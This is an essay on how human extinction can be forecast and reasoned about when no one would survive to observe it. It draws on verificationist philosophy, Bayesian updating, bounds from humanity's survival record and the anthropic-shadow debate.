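# Forecasting human extinction: how to reason about an event no one could observe afterwards

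## What is unusual about predicting our own extinction

Researchers study several possible causes of human extinction, among them asteroid impacts, engineered pathogens, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, and many people have estimated its probability. In 2017 a user named jzima posted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* on the forecasting website Metaculus. About 1,800 people have answered, and their combined forecast is 1%. The question is due to be settled on 2 January 2100, but a human could only ever settle it as "no", because a "yes" would mean that nobody was left to record the answer.

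Forecasting human extinction poses a problem for epistemology, the study of knowledge and evidence. People normally check a prediction by waiting to see what happens, and they judge forecasters by how often their predictions turn out to be right. With extinction, the only result anyone can record is that it has not happened yet.

### What counts as extinction

The UN Environment Programme's glossary defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died. Biologists also speak of functional extinction, an earlier stage at which some individuals survive, but too few to fill the species' former role in the ecosystem.

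The definition is harder to apply to humans because people disagree about who counts as human. Most take human extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, as the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*. Many futurists, however, would also count our successors as human, even entirely non-biological ones. Torres distinguished three outcomes in Salon (2023). In terminal extinction, the species dies out permanently. Final extinction adds the condition that no successors take our place. In normative extinction, successors exist but lack some attribute they ought to have. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement among philosophers about what "humanity" covers in discussions of extinction. The choice of definition affects what anyone could know afterwards, since digital descendants who outlived us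 could resolve the Metaculus question.

Human extinction is often confused with civilisational collapse and existential catastrophe. Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of the institutions, trade and technology that large societies depend on, and people can survive it. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which a risk is existential if it threatens to end the intelligent life that began on Earth prematurely, or to permanently destroy most of its potential. A collapse from which humanity never recovers would qualify, as would some dystopias in which people go on living. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. Because the definition also includes outcomes that people survive,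 probabilities of existential catastrophe and human extinction are not directly comparable.

Forecasters need thresholds that somebody can check. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues set one for "unrecoverable collapse" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, counting it as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the thresholds from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about global dangers.

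| Outcome | Threshold | People left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Possibly billions | Hadshar |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Fewer than 1 million people, or world output under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years | Under a million, or more if only output has collapsed | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Extinction, as the tournament counted it | Fewer than 5,000 people | Up to 4,999 | Hadshar |
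| Extinction in the plain sense | No people | None | Torres |

The million-year time frame is odd because a collapse would have plenty of witnesses, but none of them could live long enough to confirm that it was unrecoverable. *Homo sapiens* itself is only about 300,000 years old. Extinction in the plain sense would be complete when the last person died, but nobody would be left to observe it.

### "Will happen" and "will have happened"

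Someone who makes a plain prediction, "x will happen", speaks from the present, before the event. In *Reasoning the Disaster*, Simmons (2016) describes the future perfect, "x will have happened", as a change of position in which the speaker imagines a later time when the event is already past.

People can usually check a forecast of an ordinary event afterwards. If someone says on Monday that it will have rained by Saturday, people can check on Saturday whether it did. "By 2100 humans will have died out" has the same grammar, but if it is true, no human will be alive in 2100 to look back. The German philosopher Günter Anders makes this point in a retelling of the flood story that Simmons quotes. In it, Noah warns that after the flood it will be too late to remember anything, because nobody will be alive to do it.

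So the tense refers to a later time without implying that anyone is alive then. Whether a claim needs such a person to be true, or even meaningful, is a separate philosophical dispute.

### Four obstacles

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the best-known remark on the subject on television in October 1983. He said that nobody can test a theory about the end of the world by experiment, "or at least, not more than once" (Rowe and Beard, 2018, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*). The joke combines difficulties that can occur separately.

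One difficulty is that our species has never gone extinct, so we have no past frequency to use. Statisticians estimate frequencies from a reference class, meaning a set of past cases. An insurer pricing a fire policy, for example, counts the fires in similar houses. A class containing only *Homo sapiens* has one member and no extinctions, which suggests a frequency of zero. Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, pointed out that most species that ever existed are now extinct, so using all species as the class suggests that we will die out eventually, but not when. The lack of a precedent is a serious obstacle to estimating a probability, but it has nothing to do with whether anyone could observe the event. The first Moon landing, which hundreds of millions of people watched, had no precedent either.

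Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, which is a process, from Being Extinct, which is the state that follows. No human can observe the state, because it begins when the last survivor dies. Humans could watch nearly all of the process, though, and the last survivor might even have excellent reasons to believe that everyone else was dead.

Human extinction could never have left a record for humans to read, a problem that is easy to confuse with the lack of a precedent. If a town's archives go back 300 years and mention no flood, the townspeople can take some comfort from that, because a flood would probably have been recorded. But anyone who consults the history of their own species will find that it survived, however great the danger was. Rowe and Beard warn that people will therefore underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that remove observers, an effect known as the anthropic shadow.

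Finally, people who predict extinction could not learn from it if it happened. Sagan gave an example of how experts ordinarily discover their mistakes. In 1985 Soviet experts put the probability of a reactor meltdown at 0.0001 a year, and a reactor at Chernobyl melted down in 1986. A single meltdown does not refute an estimate of one in 10,000, especially when many reactors are running, but it gave engineers an outcome to compare with the estimate. If humans die out, no forecaster will be left to make that comparison, whether they said 90% or 1%, so the usual ways of scoring forecasts fail. Someone who makes a forecast about the year 2500 will also get no feedback, because they will be dead by then, even if others are alive to check it.

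Sagan repeated the joke in 1986 about nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight, but it fits that case less well. An international report he cited estimated that without modern farming subsidies the planet could feed some hundreds of millions of people, before counting the war's other effects. If anything like that many had survived, they would have found out whether the climate models were right, whereas human extinction would leave no people to learn the result of even one test.

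Researchers can test parts of an extinction theory in advance and repeat the tests. Sagan described how Canadian wheat and barley survive a cooling of two or three degrees with little harm but fail completely with one degree more. He also urged ecologists to expose whole communities of organisms to simulated nuclear-winter conditions. If Sagan (1983) was right in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than other claims do, that evidence has to come from testing the separate steps, because researchers can't test the final outcome.

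### Some hard cases

People who predict their own death cannot confirm it afterwards, and the same is true of humanity predicting its own extinction. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) compares Going Extinct and Being Extinct with dying and being dead, and the comparison holds in this respect. But one person's death is easier to predict and verify, because life insurers have records of millions of earlier deaths, a doctor can certify the death, and the heirs can check the prediction. Other people's deaths also show a sixty-year-old that surviving every year so far doesn't make them safe. Humanity could make the same mistake about its own survival, and we can't correct it in the same way because there is no second humanity whose extinction we could observe.

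Human extinction is unusual because no human would be left to confirm it afterwards. When another species dies out, people can record its extinction, though usually late, because the Red List, the international register of threatened species, lists a species as extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that every individual has died. Biologists usually don't see the last animal die, so they infer the extinction from searches that find nothing. Missing the last death is no great obstacle to knowing that a species is extinct, and the dodo's extinction is not in doubt.

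Extinction could also be gradual. Torres notes that if fertility stays below replacement level, the population will eventually disappear without any catastrophe. Demographers could check their forecasts against such a decline for centuries and see every step confirmed except the last. By the final generation, the outcome might be close to certain. An extinction that took a week would give forecasters almost none of this feedback.

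Humans could not observe their own extinction afterwards, but another species could. A later species that studied fossils could establish that we had died out and roughly when, as we have done for the dinosaurs, though its discovery would come too late to improve any human forecast. Forecasters have considered something close to this. The Metaculus question *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022) stands at 40%, with 93 people taking part. Metaculus plans to settle it on 1 January 3001, but seems unlikely to be able to do so if humans have died out by then.

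If extinction is defined as a population below 5,000, thousands of people could be alive to observe it, including some who had forecast it. They might have trouble confirming it, since scattered groups with no means of communication could hardly take a census. A population that small might also recover. According to Torres, estimates of the minimum viable population for humans, below which the species would lack the genetic diversity to persist, range from 150 to 40,000. A population of 4,999 falls within that range, so it might die out or it might recover. If it recovered, the forecasters would have been right about "extinction" under this definition even though humanity survived.

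### Belief before the event

Despite these obstacles, a person can still have a credence about extinction beforehand, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Rowe and Beard contrast this Bayesian view of probability with the frequentist view, on which probabilities are objective facts about how often something has happened. The frequentist view is of little use for an event that has never happened. They report that almost all scholars of existential risk accept the Bayesian view, though some policy makers, notably in public health, still distrust it.

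Evidence should change a credence, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the credence in the hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is the credence afterwards. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed evidence if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of that evidence, whether or not H is true.

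Suppose, with invented numbers, that astronomers discover a large asteroid and begin with a credence of 1% that it will hit the Earth. A first calculation of its orbit then produces a warning. Such calculations produce a warning for 90% of the asteroids that will hit and for 5% of those that will miss. So

P(hit | warning) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15.

The credence rises from 1% to about 15%. Nobody has seen an impact, and the calculation would be just as sound if the asteroid were large enough to kill everyone.

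The difficulty returns when a forecaster has to estimate the inputs. Astronomers could get the 90% and the 5% by tracking where earlier asteroids went after the first calculation, and they could base the 1% on how often asteroids of any size strike. A forecaster assessing the risk from an engineered pathogen or a new kind of machine has no comparable set of past cases. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recognises only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective judgement. Without a suitable reference class, the forecaster can't use induction and has to get both the starting credence and the likelihoods from deduction or subjective judgement.

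## Whether a claim that no one could confirm has meaning and truth

A credence needs a claim that can be true or false, and some philosophers have held that a claim nobody could ever check is neither. According to their doctrine, verificationism, a sentence about the world has meaning only if some possible experience would show whether it is true. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s, made the doctrine famous and used it mainly against metaphysics. C. I. Lewis (1934), in *Experience and Meaning*, translates a passage from their manifesto in which one example is "The ground of the world is the Unconscious". The Circle asked what the speaker of such a sentence meant, rather than calling it false, and concluded that it expressed a feeling about life and asserted nothing.

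A sceptic could turn the same doctrine on extinction:

1. A factual claim has meaning only if someone could verify it.
2. Verifying a claim takes a verifier.
3. Extinction removes every human verifier.
4. So "humanity has gone extinct" has no meaning.

If this argument were right, every forecast of extinction would be meaningless, whether the probability was 90% or 1%. But the argument is invalid as stated, because the second premise requires a verifier of any kind, while the third rules out only human ones. A later species might do the checking. To make the argument valid, the sceptic has to suppose that every mind in the universe disappears along with ours. Philosophers argued about that case in the 1930s, and their answers also cover the less extreme case of human extinction alone.

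The conclusion also conflicts with the Vienna Circle's view that the denial of a meaningless sentence is meaningless too. Anyone can verify that "humanity has not gone extinct" by looking at another person, so that sentence has meaning, and so must its denial, "humanity has gone extinct". A sceptic might answer that the latter has meaning today and will lose it when the last person dies, but this would not affect forecasters, who speak while it still has meaning.

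### Lewis and the stars

Lewis first gave his paper as an address to the American Philosophical Association in December 1933. He agreed with the Vienna Circle that a meaningful claim has to connect with experience somewhere, but he worried about how strictly to apply this requirement. On the strictest reading, I can verify things only for myself and only at the present moment, so "I'll have a toothache tomorrow" can mean nothing beyond what I feel and picture now. Lewis called this a reduction to absurdity and said that nobody intended it. But if people can mean things beyond their present experience, we need an account of how far beyond it their meaning can extend.

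Lewis worked through claims that were increasingly hard to check. He could confirm that his watch was on the table by picking it up. In 1933 no one had seen the far side of the moon or had any way to get there, but it either had mountains or it didn't. (A Soviet probe photographed it in 1959.) Electrons were harder still because they were too small for any microscope. Lewis thought that people who picture electrons as tiny bullets are still saying something meaningful, provided they would recognise the evidence if it ever appeared.

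Lewis used such cases to distinguish two senses of "verifiable". In the first, we would recognise certain experiences as confirming the claim if we were in a position to have them. In the second, we can get to those experiences, step by step, from where we are. Knowledge may require the second, because knowing a claim requires some assurance that it is true, and whatever prevents us from checking it may also prevent that assurance. Meaning requires only the first, and Lewis wrote that for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the experience is mine, yours or nobody's, or whether it ever happens.

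His best-known example is the hypothesis that the stars "would still go on in their courses" even if every mind vanished. He granted that no human could verify it, and said this predicament "prevents assurance of truth but does not affect meaning". He took the same view of a future in which humanity has ended and all consciousness "will have disappeared".

If Lewis is right, the sceptical argument uses "could" in two different senses. Its first premise is plausible if it means that we would recognise the evidence, but the other premises show only that nobody would have access to it. We know well enough what the evidence for extinction would be. Anyone who understands "there is nobody in this house" can understand "there is nobody on this island", and can understand "there is nobody on Earth" in the same way.

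### Schlick: verification as a logical possibility

Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna Circle, replied to Lewis in *Meaning and verification*, which came out in July 1936, shortly after Schlick's death (Ferrari 2019, *Lewis and Schlick*). He still maintained that the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification, but he thought that he and Lewis hardly disagreed, because he required only that verification be logically possible.

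Schlick calls something empirically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature, and logically possible if we can describe it without breaking the rules for our words. "Rivers flow uphill" describes something empirically impossible but logically possible, so it is false but meaningful. "The child was naked, but wore a long white nightgown" is nonsense, because our rules for "naked" exclude wearing a nightgown. Schlick rested meaning on logic alone because we are often unsure what the laws of nature permit. If meaning depended on those laws, it would come in degrees, and we would need research to find out whether a sentence meant anything, even though we can't test a sentence before knowing what it means.

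He therefore considered claims about the far side of the moon meaningful, because we can describe what a person there would see and touch, even if the laws of nature ruled out the journey. He could also easily imagine witnessing the funeral of his own body, so he considered life after death an ordinary empirical hypothesis with a simple test, "Wait until you die!"

Schlick also told people to wait when they asked how anyone could verify a statement about the future. Waiting can't verify a true forecast of extinction, because no one will be left to wait. By his standard, however, this obstacle is only empirical, because we can describe, without breaking any rule of language, a visitor from another planet who lands and finds no people.

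The disappearance of all minds is a harder case for Schlick. "Someone observes that there are no observers" seems contradictory, much like his example of a naked child wearing a nightgown. On his last pages, Schlick answered that verification without a mind is logically possible because experience in its original form belongs to nobody. He argued that people have no reason to call their experience theirs until they discover that it depends on one particular body. Schlick was defending the claim that stars don't need observers, but most people will find that easier to believe than his premise that experiences don't need anyone to have them.

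Schlick's argument from the evidence was stronger. Astronomers state the laws of motion without mentioning human bodies, and human deaths alter the course of the stars no more than a volcanic eruption does. He concluded that we can be as sure of Lewis's sentence as of the best-founded laws of physics.

### Carnap: evidence that comes beforehand

Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, agreed with that conclusion but not with Schlick's way of reaching it. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap no longer required complete verification. He required only that a sentence be confirmable, meaning that we know under what conditions observations would support it. The support can be partial and can come before the event.

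His example is the planetary system, c. Let t₀ be the present and d a million years. P₁ is the planets' present arrangement, and P₂ is the arrangement that astronomers calculate for a million years from now. Then

(t)[P₁(c, t) ⊃ P₂(c, t + d)]

P₁(c, t₀)

therefore P₂(c, t₀ + d).

The first line means that whenever the planets are in arrangement P₁, they are in arrangement P₂ a million years later. It follows from the laws of celestial mechanics, which astronomers have tested many times. They have also observed the present arrangement, given in the second line. The prediction in the last line follows from these two, so it has strong support today, without anyone waiting a million years to check it.

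Now let P₃(t) mean that there are no living beings in the world at time t. Carnap rewrites the sentence about the stars as

P₃(t₀ + d) ⊃ P₂(c, t₀ + d),

or "if there are no living beings in a million years, the planets will be in arrangement P₂". Since the laws of celestial mechanics are independent of whether anything is alive, this has the same support as the prediction about the planets alone. Carnap's point removes the sting from the sceptic's second premise. Gathering evidence does take somebody, but that person can be alive now.

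This falls short of evidence for extinction itself. Carnap confirmed a claim about where the planets will be if living things have gone, but he said we have no well-confirmed predictions about whether living things will exist then. Confirming a forecast of extinction in his way would require laws that lead from the present state of the world to one without people. For a large asteroid on a known orbit, astronomers have such laws up to the moment of impact, but not for who would survive it. Nobody has anything comparable for a war or a new pathogen.

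### Alai's objection

In *Stars and Minds* (2016), the Italian philosopher Mario Alai argues that the positivists Schlick and Carnap accepted Lewis's sentence about the stars but not the proposition it expresses. He explains the difference in *Scientific Realism, Metaphysical Antirealism and the No Miracle Arguments* (2020) with Schlick's example of a castle in a park. Suppose someone says that the castle was there last night, when nobody was looking. As Alai reads Schlick, this is true because people had castle-like sensations yesterday and again this morning, and because such sensations have never vanished just because everyone went away. On this reading, the sentence is about sensations. If the sentence about the stars works the same way, a positivist can assert it without holding that the stars exist independently of minds.

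Forecasters who say "humanity will be extinct by 2100" mean that no people will be left by then. If the claim were instead about the evidence we have now, it would be true whenever that evidence pointed towards extinction, and nothing that happened by 2100 could make it false.

It is less clear whether Schlick still held such a theory in 1936. Alai takes the castle example from a 1932 paper. In the reply to Lewis, Schlick called it absurd to treat statements about the future as statements about present expectations, and he refused to call a physical body a complex of sense-data. Alai also credits Carnap with showing, in *Testability and Meaning*, that no number of claims about sensations can exhaust the meaning of one claim about an ordinary object. Both men seem to have partly abandoned the theory Alai attacks, without fully working out a replacement.

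Alai argues for mind-independent objects on the grounds that they explain why experience is so orderly. Suppose there were only sensations, with 10,000 different ones possible each second. The probability of a single smooth minute would be 1 in 10,000⁶⁰, yet we have smooth minutes all the time. This is a good argument that something lies behind our sensations, but it doesn't quite establish Lewis's sentence. Someone could suppose that the stars are real and obey the known laws only for as long as some mind exists. Astronomers have made all their observations while minds existed, so those observations are equally likely under this hypothesis and the ordinary one. We can still give it a much lower prior credence, because it adds a condition that nobody has reason to believe.

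### Seen to fail, never seen to succeed

Even if "Humans will be extinct by 2100" has a meaning, people could only ever observe that it was false, as with the Metaculus question. Small changes in the wording change which outcome people could observe.

| Claim | Could people observe that it was true? | Could people observe that it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans will be extinct by 2100 | No | Yes, in 2100 |
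| Humans will still exist in 2100 | Yes, in 2100 | No |
| Humans will go extinct some day | No | No |
| The population will fall below 5,000 by 2100 | Yes, if the survivors can count one another | Yes, in 2100 |

The undated claim does worst, because every further year of survival is compatible with extinction later on.

General laws have a similar asymmetry. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it, since there may always be another swan to check. That asymmetry comes from the logical form of the sentence and holds for every observer. The asymmetry in the table depends on who is left to look, and Schlick's visitor from another planet could observe either outcome.

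Life after death is a closer parallel. Lewis remarked that no observation or experiment open to science could disprove it. People who follow Schlick's advice to wait until they die may find out that they have survived, but they can't find out that they haven't. Similarly, humans could find out that "Humans will still exist in 2100" is true, but not that it is false. So any list people keep of extinction forecasts whose dates have passed will contain only failures, however good the reasons for the forecasts were.

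### The imagined spectator

In a 1915 essay on war and death, Sigmund Freud wrote that we cannot imagine our own death, because whenever we try, we are still there as spectators. The same seems to happen when people picture the Earth after humanity. They see empty streets and trees growing through roofs as if they were standing in the road. The sceptic can revive the argument by saying that if nobody can picture a world without observers, perhaps nobody knows what the phrase means.

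George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher, had similarly argued that no one can conceive of a tree that nobody is thinking of, since whoever conceives of it is thinking of it. Lewis rejected this, replying that we can meaningfully think of inventions that nobody has ever thought of and numbers that no one will ever count. Someone who thinks "there are numbers no one will ever count" has not counted them by thinking so. Berkeley mistakes a fact about the thinking for a fact about the thing thought about.

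Lewis conceded that we use a spectator of a kind, since we picture a world without minds in terms of what a mind like ours would experience if one were there. This imagined spectator helps us specify what that world is like but is not part of it.

Schlick conceded less, because he denied that meaning depends on pictures at all. While writing his paper, he tried and failed to imagine the shape of a capital G in German print, yet he could still talk sense about the letter and knew he would recognise it if he saw it. He thought we can also speak meaningfully of a universe with ten dimensions, which nobody can really imagine. This reply is safer, since Freud may well be right about what people can picture. If he is, his finding about human psychology might help explain why extinction is hard to take seriously, but it doesn't affect what the word means.

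### Whether the forecast is already true or false

A meaningful claim about the future might still lack a truth value today. Aristotle raised the problem with the sentence "there will be a sea battle tomorrow". If the sentence is already true, it may seem that nobody can prevent the battle. Some philosophers accept that it is already true or false but deny that this rules out prevention, because its truth depends on what the admirals freely decide to do. Others hold that it is neither true nor false until the outcome is settled.

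Extinction makes little difference to this debate. The truth of "humans will be extinct by 2100" depends on whether anyone is alive then, not on whether anyone finds out. Even if the future is open, the sentence can become true later without an observer. Forecasters can have a credence on either view, since those who think the future is open can treat it as a credence that the sentence will become true. They also don't need to regard the disaster as fixed, which the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy recommends as a way to prevent it.

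The claim that humanity is extinct poses a special problem only for people who tie truth to what somebody could properly assert. As Alai explains, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam once held that a sentence means only that the conditions for asserting it are met, by the standards of a linguistic community. After extinction there would be no community and no such standards, so on this theory it would be hard to say how "humanity is extinct" could be true. That seems a good reason to reject the theory.

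### Meillassoux on times without us

Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant came to the question in a different way. The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux coined the term "correlationism" for the view that we have access only to the relation between thought and things, and not to things as they are apart from thought. *Metaphysics, Speculation, Correlation* (Meillassoux, 2011) traces the view to an argument much like Berkeley's: as soon as I claim to think of something independent of my thought, I am thinking of it.

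Meillassoux tests correlationism on the distant past. Scientists use radioactive decay to date events from before there was life on Earth. Kant's followers can reply that we construct this past by working backwards from present experience. Meillassoux grants that this might work for Roman history, because that time was once present to the Romans. Before there was life, there was nobody for whom anything could be present. So on the correlationist account, the formation of the Earth belongs to a past that was never a present, and it did not take place at the date scientists give for it. Meillassoux asks whether a correlationist can accept the scientists' statements in the sense they intend. He says that merely insisting that the universe came first would be naive.

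As Backman (2017) notes in *The End of the World after the End of Finitude*, Meillassoux also applies the argument to events after human extinction. He adds an argument from mortality. Correlationists usually agree that we really could cease to exist. But if that possibility existed only in relation to our thinking, it could not be the possibility of our absence. Anyone who accepts that we could cease to exist has therefore already accepted that thought can reach a reality that contains no thought.

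Graham Harman, an American philosopher, objects in *Meillassoux’s Virtual Future* (2011) that none of this has much to do with time. Meillassoux thinks a vase that falls and smashes in an empty country house poses no problem for correlationism, since anyone there would have seen it fall. Harman can't see why that reply works for the vase but not for the Big Bang. If it works for both, correlationists can handle the time after humanity much as Lewis did, by describing what an observer would have found.

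Forecasters have a further reason to hesitate over Meillassoux's own position. He holds that the laws of nature can change at any moment for no reason, and that we cannot call such a change improbable because the possible laws do not form a total from which to calculate a probability. Carnap's support for statements about a lifeless future depended on the laws continuing to hold. On Meillassoux's view, those statements have meaning, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that they are true.

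### Lyotard and Brassier on the death of the sun

In his 1980s essay *Can Thought Go On without a Body?*, Jean-François Lyotard considered the death of the sun in about 4.5 billion years. When one person dies, others survive to think about the death, but if the sun's death destroys everyone, nobody will think about it afterwards. Lyotard took this to put the event beyond ordinary philosophical reflection on death. But people can think about the event before it happens, as astronomers do now. Lewis had already distinguished the time when someone considers a claim from the time when they would verify it.

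Thinkers might also outlive the sun by leaving the Earth, and Lyotard discussed whether machines could carry thought on. In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), Ray Brassier argued that this escape would eventually fail, because in something like a trillion trillion trillion years matter itself will have broken down into elementary particles, leaving nowhere to go. Brassier thinks Meillassoux relies too heavily on dates, since a correlationist can claim "before us" and "after us" as parts of our own timeline. He therefore argues that extinction is more than a future event, because it already bears on thought, and in that sense everything is dead already. He welcomes this because, in a line Backman quotes, "Thinking has interests that do not coincide with those of living".

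The word "already" is the problem. A species that will certainly go extinct still exists today, just as a person who will certainly die is still alive. If all thought must end eventually, "humans will go extinct some day" is true, but we learn almost nothing from this about whether they will be extinct by 2100.

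## What a record of survival says about the risk

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if the risk of extinction were high every year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of this record to set an upper limit on the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease. The limit doesn't depend on a list of hazards, so it also covers natural causes that nobody has thought of.

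### How survival counts as evidence

Suppose that humans have the same small chance m of dying out each year. To survive t years they have to get through every one of them, and the chance of that is very nearly

e^(−mt).

If the annual extinction rate, m, is 1 in 100 million, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−0.002), or 99.8%. If m is 7 in 100,000, the chance is e^(−14), or a little under one in a million. Our survival is therefore about a million times more probable under the low rate, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by about a million.

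This is a ratio of likelihoods, not the probability that the low rate is correct. Someone who starts out 99% sure of the high rate ends up with odds of about 10,000 to one against it, but someone who starts out confident enough will still believe it.

The limit depends on when the record begins. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each rate with the baseline of 1 in 100 million a year:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk disfavoured 10 to 1 | Yearly risk disfavoured a million to 1 |
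|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The risk need not have been constant. If it varied, the same calculation limits its average over the period.

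The limits also fit other evidence. High estimates from fossils put a typical mammal species' extinction rate at about 1.8 per million years, well below 1 in 87,000 a year. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent than once in 87,000 years, with one estimate putting them at one every 17,000 years, but people can survive them. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

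A short record is much weaker evidence. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about eight decades. If the risk of extinction from them were 0.1% per decade, the chance of surviving eight decades would be 0.999⁸, or 99%. If the risk were 10%, the chance would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about 2.3 to 1, and someone who began undecided between the two should now consider the lower one 70% likely. Humanity would have to survive for about 1,300 years under the same conditions for the ratio to reach a million to one.

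### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think even the long record is misleading, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion in evidence that occurs when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) concluded that we can't infer from the Earth's long survival that deadly cosmic events are rare. They wrote that the average region of space might be sterilised every 10,000 years, and we might just have been extremely lucky.

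In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) coined the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of past catastrophes that we could not find in our own record because they would have prevented our existence. They used a Toba-scale eruption to show how far this shadow could mislead people.

In their example, the chance p of such an eruption in a given million years is 0.5, and the chance q that humans survive one is 0.1. Imagine 200 planets like ours. About 100 of them have no eruption, and their people all survive. The other 100 have an eruption, and people survive on only 10. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, of which 10 have an eruption in their past. In symbols, the chance of an eruption given survival is

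pq / (1 − p + pq) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

The survivors find eruptions in one history out of 11, although the true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times larger. Ćirković and colleagues call this factor the overconfidence parameter, and it grows without limit as q, the chance of surviving an eruption, approaches zero. They concluded that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events nobody could survive.

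If they were right, this would matter for the hazards they named, such as asteroid and comet impacts, giant eruptions, exploding stars and strong solar flares, to the extent that estimates of their frequency come from traces on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere is less prone to this problem. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and their count doesn't depend on which ones have already hit us.

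Ćirković and colleagues also looked for the anthropic shadow in a plot of known impact craters by size and age. The plot showed no very large recent craters, but this is weak evidence because large craters are so rare that a few points determine the pattern. A reader replotted the data in a discussion called *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* and found even less sign of a shadow than in the original graph.

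### A limit that does not rely on our survival

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that the selection effect could not have distorted, and one candidate was the survival of the other planets. Some physicists had worried that particle accelerators might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. If cosmic rays often set off such disasters naturally, some of the other planets in the solar system should have been destroyed by now, and we would probably still exist to observe that they were gone.

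This doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in which space drops to a lower energy state and destroys everything in it. The destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed.

If sterilising events were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, because planets that formed late would seldom get the chance to produce any. To work out when a typical observer's planet would have formed, Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t after the Big Bang and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region of space survives to time t if it is sterilised once every τ years on average.

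The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events came more often than once in 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed this late. If they came more often than once in 1.1 billion years, the share would be below 0.1%. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilising events happen at most about once per billion years. An earlier safety report had estimated that nature produces collisions like those in accelerators at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Combining that estimate with their own limit, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

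### Thomas's reply

Tegmark and Bostrom reached a reassuring answer, but they thought they had to do so without using our survival as evidence. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that they could have used it. He accepts that we could never find a fatal catastrophe in our own past, but he argues that the absence of one can still be informative, because what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, not on what other evidence we could have had.

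The usual case for the anthropic shadow relies on an analogy with fishing. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little about the smaller fish, since her net could not have held them. Similarly, the argument goes, our history could not have contained an eruption that caused human extinction.

Thomas then supposes that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. The large holes are now strong evidence that the pond contains no small fish. Sarah still could not have caught a small fish, so that alone can't explain why her evidence was weak in the original story. It was weak because the size of the holes was unrelated to the fish in the pond. Our existence, however, is related to the rate of fatal eruptions, because a low rate makes it more likely that anyone is here.

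Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars to test whether it matters who observes that a species has survived. Jack belongs to the nth generation of a species that a volcano could have wiped out. Jill's people face no danger, so she would have been alive to see that Jack's species had died out. When she finds Earth inhabited, this is clearly evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

Now suppose Jack and Jill both know how often volcanoes have erupted on Earth, the chance of surviving an eruption, and that Jack and Jill both exist. The only relevant difference in their knowledge is that one knows "I am Jack" and the other knows "I am Jill". Given everything else they know, each had to be one or the other, and the chance of an eruption does not make either more likely. So learning which one they are should not change their estimate of that chance, and Jack should agree with Jill.

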